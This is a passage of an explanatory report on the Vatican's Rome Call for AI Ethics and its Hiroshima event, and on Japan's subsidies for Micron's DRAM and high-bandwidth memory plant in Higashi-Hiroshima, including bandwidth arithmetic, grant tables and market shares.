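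The comparison works best for weapons. Governments compete for military advantage in both technologies and fear that if they hold back, their rivals won't. The two would also be directly linked if armed forces used AI in nuclear operations. At the July 2026 conference in Rome, more than 200 Nobel laureates, academics and others signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. "We must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear", they wrote (quoted in Interaksyon, *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration*, 2026). *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that they want a treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations.

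The comparison is weaker in other respects. In a speech in Hiroshima, Brad Smith of Microsoft said that the atom was a weapon before it was a tool, whereas AI began as a tool and regulation should keep it from becoming a weapon (summarised in Ichikawa, 2024, *Religious Leaders, Academic Experts, and Tech Leaders Discuss AI Ethics for Peace*). This is hopeful, but the organisers stated in their Appeal a day later that AI-enhanced drones were reportedly already attacking people on battlefields.

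Nuclear weapons are also easier to control than AI. They require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and can be measured by inspectors. Anyone who obtains the weights of a trained AI model can copy them. The advanced chips that run such models are easier to track, but most are used for civilian work. Unlike a bomb, an AI model also has behaviour of its own and can act in ways its developers did not intend.

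Most of the Rome Call deals with problems that arise when companies and public bodies use AI every day, such as bias, loss of privacy and unexplained decisions. The atomic bombing offers little guidance on these. The organisers want the world to abolish nuclear weapons, but nobody in Hiroshima proposed to abolish AI, which Paglia called "a great tool with unlimited possibilities of application". Building ethics into the design makes sense for software that sorts job applications but very little sense for a nuclear bomb. Hiroshima's history therefore supports the Appeal, which focuses on war, much better than it supports the Call.

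That history also complicates the argument for human control. American leaders decided to bomb Hiroshima, and pilots carried out the order. Leaving such decisions to people does not prevent mass killing, although it does mean there is someone to hold responsible.

### Does signing change anything?

Critics doubted the Call from the start. Fortune (2020) expected it to face the same criticisms as other AI ethics charters, namely that it was vague, impractical and short of enforcement mechanisms. It also noted that Google, Amazon and Facebook had not signed. In TechTarget's *The pope with Microsoft and IBM calls for AI ethics*, Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called the principles "an impossible dream". He argued that concepts such as privacy and bias depend on the limits of the technology and mean different things in different cultures.

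A more serious charge is "ethics washing", in which companies make ethical promises to deflect criticism and avoid regulation. Signatories of the Rome Call face no audits or penalties, and they are not even asked to publish reports, as participants in the G7 process are. A company can therefore appear in public alongside the Vatican while taking on almost no obligations.

Signing may also benefit companies commercially. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, told Religion News Service that clients increasingly want reassurance about bias, discrimination and privacy. A signature may reassure them without giving them any information about the product. Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) reported that the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, instead wanted companies to give outside researchers access and protect whistleblowers.

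Benanti replies that the critics have misunderstood the Call's purpose. Vatican City AI's *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, a page on an anonymous website, quotes him as saying that it is "not about evaluation or compliance" but a voluntary "offer of value". Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor at the Academy, set a higher standard when the software company Salesforce signed in October 2025. The RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican body that promotes the Call, quotes him in *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) as saying that the point was "translating ethics into practice". It seems hard to know whether companies have done this unless somebody checks.

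A public promise can still be useful, because employees, customers and journalists can quote it back at a company that breaks it. This works better when the promise is precise, and a promise to make AI "reliable" is so vague that few companies would ever have to admit breaking it.

Evidence that the Call has changed a company's conduct is hard to find, and nobody has shown that it made any company's AI safer or fairer. In a press release on the day of the signing, IBM (2024) described its AI ethics board, its risk assessments and its Principles for Trust and Transparency, which it had introduced in 2018, two years before the Call. Neither IBM's release nor the Salesforce announcement mentions a product that the company changed, delayed or withdrew because of the Call. The Call may have had subtler effects, for instance on teaching, since 40 educational institutions took part in a Rome Call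 summit in 2022.

### The Rome Call since Hiroshima

The chip designer Qualcomm signed the Call in June 2025, and Salesforce followed in October. The RenAIssance Foundation also added several religious and educational groups to its civil society page between October 2025 and January 2026. When it welcomed Salesforce, the foundation listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier supporters from the technology industry. It did not mention Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

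The organisers of the Hiroshima event have done some follow-up work. According to the RenAIssance Foundation, the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace agreed on 16 November 2026 to cooperate more closely on AI ethics, with interreligious dialogue at the centre. The foundation had also signed an agreement with the UN-mandated University for Peace, as it announced in *Peace and AI* (2026). Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) still presents the six principles and traces them to the 2024 gathering, although they date from 2020.

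Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about protecting the human person in the age of AI, on 25 May 2026. In it he called for robust regulation and asked developers to put the common good before profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). On 30 October, at a meeting the Academy helped organise, he told AI researchers that many of the right principles were already known and that the world now needed institutions to put them into practice, with independent oversight and remedies for people whom AI harms.

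## Micron's memory plant and its Japanese subsidies

Micron's memory plant in Higashi-Hiroshima, a separate city east of Hiroshima, is the area's other link with AI besides the voluntary promises of the G7's Code and the Rome Call. Since 2022 the Japanese government has promised the company up to ¥774.5 billion in aid, mostly through the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

### Why AI processors wait for memory

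The plant makes DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds the data a computer is working on. A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the data disappear when the power goes off.

Ordinary DRAM chips sit some distance from the processor and exchange data with it over relatively few wires. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a manufacturer cuts a silicon wafer into individual chips, or dies, and stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die. Vertical metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, connect the layers. The stack sits right beside the processor on a shared piece of silicon, which has room for thousands of short wires connecting the two.

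Memory bandwidth is the number of data pins multiplied by the data rate per pin, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes. A stack of HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 pins. At 8 gigabits per second each, it moves 2,048 gigabytes per second. An ordinary DDR5 memory module, with 64 pins at 6.4 gigabits per second, moves about 51 gigabytes per second, a fortieth as much.

This matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor normally has to read all of the model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the processor has eight HBM4 stacks. Together the stacks deliver 16,384 gigabytes per second, so the processor can read the weights about 234 times a second and write at most that many tokens for a single user, however fast it does arithmetic. With one DDR5 module, each token would take more than a second.

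Real systems are slower than this limit, partly because the processor also has to read stored data about the conversation so far. Companies can serve many users together, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each user. This raises total output but does not make any one user's answer arrive faster. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so the processor reads less data.

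### What happens in Hiroshima and what happens elsewhere

Micron develops DRAM and processes DRAM wafers in Higashi-Hiroshima. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in July 2026 that the plant had made the company's first HBM production wafer, according to The Next Web's *Micron breaks ground on $9bn Hiroshima expansion to chase AI memory demand* (2026). The plant is also a main production base for "1-beta" DRAM, the generation Micron has used in its HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI platform. Micron plans to move HBM4 to the next generation, "1-gamma", according to TrendForce's *Micron Breaks Ground on Hiroshima Fab Expansion* (2026). Each new generation has smaller memory cells, so a wafer holds more data.

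A finished wafer must still be packaged before it becomes HBM. Micron chose Singapore for a new HBM packaging plant, which is due to start operating in 2026, with a larger increase in capacity from 2027. Another company, often TSMC of Taiwan, then mounts the HBM stacks beside the processor. Even after the expansion, Japan will probably depend on factories abroad to turn Hiroshima's wafers into working AI hardware.

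METI's summary of the latest plan lists the main product as "next-generation DRAM" for data centres, cars, medical devices and other uses. It does not mention HBM, although press reports usually describe the expansion as an HBM project. Micron therefore appears free to decide how to split the output between HBM and ordinary memory.

### From Elpida to the 2023 summit

In the 1980s Micron complained to American officials about cheap Japanese memory chips, and the pressure helped bring about a 1986 agreement that set minimum prices for them in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Japanese companies later lost their lead to Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in 1999 to form what became Elpida, which ran the Hiroshima plant. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 and Micron bought it the following year, which left Japan without a DRAM maker of its own.

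METI approved its first production grant for 1-beta DRAM at the plant on 30 September 2022. According to METI's summary, Micron intended at the time to bring extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to Hiroshima only if it became necessary and made economic sense.

Lithography is the step in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the older technique, so it can print finer patterns in fewer steps. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them.

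Micron committed to EUV in May 2023. It planned to spend up to ¥500 billion and make 1-gamma DRAM in Hiroshima, which would be the first use of EUV for mass production in Japan. The company presented the plan to Kishida on 18 May, the day before the G7 summit opened, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). They met at the Prime Minister's Office in Tokyo. The plan played no part in the leaders' decision to start talks on AI rules.

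On 21 May, the last day of the summit, China's internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The review had begun in March, so the summit cannot have caused it, but the timing of the announcement attracted attention. Micron said the investigation put half of its China sales at risk (Taipei Times, 2023).

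METI approved the new plan on 3 October 2023, during a slump in the memory market. Micron cut about 10 per cent of its staff worldwide that year. The minister, Nishimura Yasutoshi, acknowledged that chip companies were struggling but argued that it was a good time to invest because he expected generative AI, data centres and self-driving cars to need more memory. Micron installed the plant's first EUV machine in the summer of 2025, according to AllMind's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

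### The 2025 award and the new cleanroom

On 12 September 2025 METI approved a project three times as large. Micron plans to spend about ¥1.5 trillion on equipment and buildings for the DRAM generation after 1-gamma. METI offered up to ¥500 billion towards this and up to ¥36 billion for research on memory for edge AI, which runs on devices such as cars and phones rather than in data centres.

Construction of a new cleanroom, the dust-free hall where machines process wafers, began with a ceremony on 4 July 2026. The first phase covers about 28,000 square metres. Kishida, by then a former prime minister, attended with METI's minister, Akazawa Ryosei.

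Reports of the ceremony gave dates that are hard to reconcile. The Next Web expected the expanded plant to ship its first chips around summer 2028. But according to Micron's announcement, carried by I-Connect007, equipment installation would start in the second half of that year. DRAM takes months to make, so a machine that arrived in July could hardly produce chips for sale by August.

The earliest chips will probably come from machines in existing buildings, and the new cleanroom will add to output later. The plan in METI's summary covers the whole plant and has Micron installing equipment from April 2026, which is long before the new cleanroom could hold any. First shipments are due between June and August 2028, and continuous production between March and May 2030.

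### How much Japan is paying

METI's list of approved chip projects gives the cost of each Micron project and the maximum production grant. The table adds the two research grants.

| Approved | Product | Project cost (¥ billion) | Production aid (¥ billion) | Research aid (¥ billion) | Production aid as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 1-beta DRAM | 139.4 | 46.47 | none | 33% |
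| October 2023 | 1-gamma DRAM | 500 | 167 | 25 | 33% |
| September 2025 | Next-generation DRAM | 1,500 | 500 | 36 | 33% |
| Total | | 2,139.4 | 713.47 | 61 | 33% |

Production and research aid total ¥774.47 billion. The figures in a 2026 plan by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat for a chip industry cluster in the prefecture give the same total.

The Next Web wrote that this money "covers close to half of the new investment", but that compares aid for three projects with the cost of one. The two grants approved in 2025 total ¥536 billion, or about 36 per cent of ¥1.5 trillion, and the production grant alone is a third.

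METI also paid a third of the cost of two projects by Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, so Micron does not seem to have received special treatment. The law allows grants of up to half the cost, according to NEDO, the state agency that pays them. TSMC was promised a larger share than either memory company, almost half the cost of its first plant in southern Japan.

These figures are all maximums, and NEDO pays only after a company has reported on its work. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the production fund had spent about ¥831 billion across all companies, out of roughly ¥2.16 trillion promised, so much of Micron's latest grant is presumably still unpaid.

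The total, however, leaves out public works that Micron needs. A new industrial water supply for the plant, for example, will cost about ¥5 billion, and local governments are widening roads and expanding sewage treatment.

### What METI expects in return

METI is subsidizing the plant mainly to secure Japan's supply of memory chips. Cars, medical equipment and telephone networks need memory, and a war or trade dispute could cut off imports. Akazawa said at the groundbreaking that Micron's investment had immense strategic value because Micron was the only company making DRAM in Japan, according to 李 in *HBM竞赛升级！美光日本90亿美元扩建项目开工，预计2028年出货*. METI also hopes for skilled jobs outside the big cities and closer cooperation with the United States.

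Under the 2025 plan, Micron is to continue production for at least ten years. If memory runs short and the government asks for more, the company will raise output "as far as possible" and concentrate on the products requested. Micron does not promise to reserve any chips for Japanese customers, which limits how much this helps.

In 2023, about 80 per cent of the plant's spending on production, including materials, electricity and maintenance, went to suppliers in Japan. TrendForce, citing *The Japan Times*, applied the figure to chip materials alone. METI records the 80 per cent share as evidence of a stable supply chain, but its summary sets no minimum for future local purchasing.

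### Should Japan subsidise such a profitable company?

Micron no longer seems to need help. It made a net profit of about $85 billion on revenue of $133 billion in the fiscal year that ended in August 2026, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). At July's exchange rate, the whole Hiroshima project costs about $9.3 billion, or roughly 40 days' profit. All the aid Japan has promised since 2022 equals about three weeks' profit.

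Some of this is hindsight, since METI could not have counted on such profits in October 2023, and Nishimura's argument for investing in a slump was reasonable. That argument is harder to apply to the largest award, which METI approved in September 2025. Micron had just finished a year with an operating profit of $9.8 billion, and demand for AI memory was already strong.

The better defence of the subsidies is that Micron can build elsewhere. It is building factories in Idaho and New York, and has received a US government grant for the Idaho site. Even if it has enough money to build in Japan, it may prefer a country that offers more. The Cabinet Secretariat's cluster plan warns that without more water and sewage capacity, Hiroshima could lose Micron's next investment, worth several trillion yen. But the plan also asks for more national funding, and stressing this risk helps justify that request.

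The published documents do not show how much Micron would have invested in Hiroshima without the grants, which is the information needed to settle the argument. The plant, its engineers and its suppliers were already there, which suggests that Micron would have invested something anyway. Grants worth a third of the cost may have been more than was needed to persuade the company.

The grants are also an expensive way to create jobs. Micron expects the expansion to lead to more than 1,000 jobs, so the 2025 award is worth up to ¥536 million per job. There are wider benefits, as 51 related companies have set up or invested nearby since 2021. But one drawback for residents is traffic. When the city surveyed ten junctions around the plant in July 2025, it found morning queues of up to 1.6 kilometres.

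Supply security remains the strongest reason for the aid, and it applies better to ordinary DRAM than to HBM. Japanese carmakers and hospitals need DRAM no matter who leads in AI. HBM goes into AI processors that companies mostly design and assemble outside Japan, so making HBM wafers in Hiroshima gives Japan some influence over the supply chain but little independence.

### Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung

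Three companies supply practically all of the world's HBM, and Micron is the smallest. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimates for HBM in the first half of the year. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) gives figures for all DRAM from the research firm TrendForce.

| Company | Share of HBM revenue, Jan–Mar 2026 | Share of HBM revenue, Apr–Jun 2026 | Share of all DRAM revenue, Jul–Sep 2026 |
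|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

Micron was level with Samsung in HBM at the start of 2026 and had fallen well behind by the summer. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for July to September at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein based the estimate on South Korean export statistics, so it is fairly rough.

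Micron has plenty of customers despite its smaller share. The Next Web reported in July that the company could fill only half to two-thirds of its HBM orders, and by the end of September it had contracts for most of its 2027 supply. The commercial case for expanding in Hiroshima is that more factory space would let Micron sell more.

Micron's competitors are also expanding, which creates a risk of oversupply. Samsung plans to open new production lines in 2028 and 2030, and SK Hynix expects to start production at another plant in the first half of 2029, at about the time Micron will be filling its new cleanroom. Memory makers have often built too much during a boom and then lost money when prices collapsed. If that happens again, Micron may want to cut production in Hiroshima, which would test its ten-year commitment to METI.
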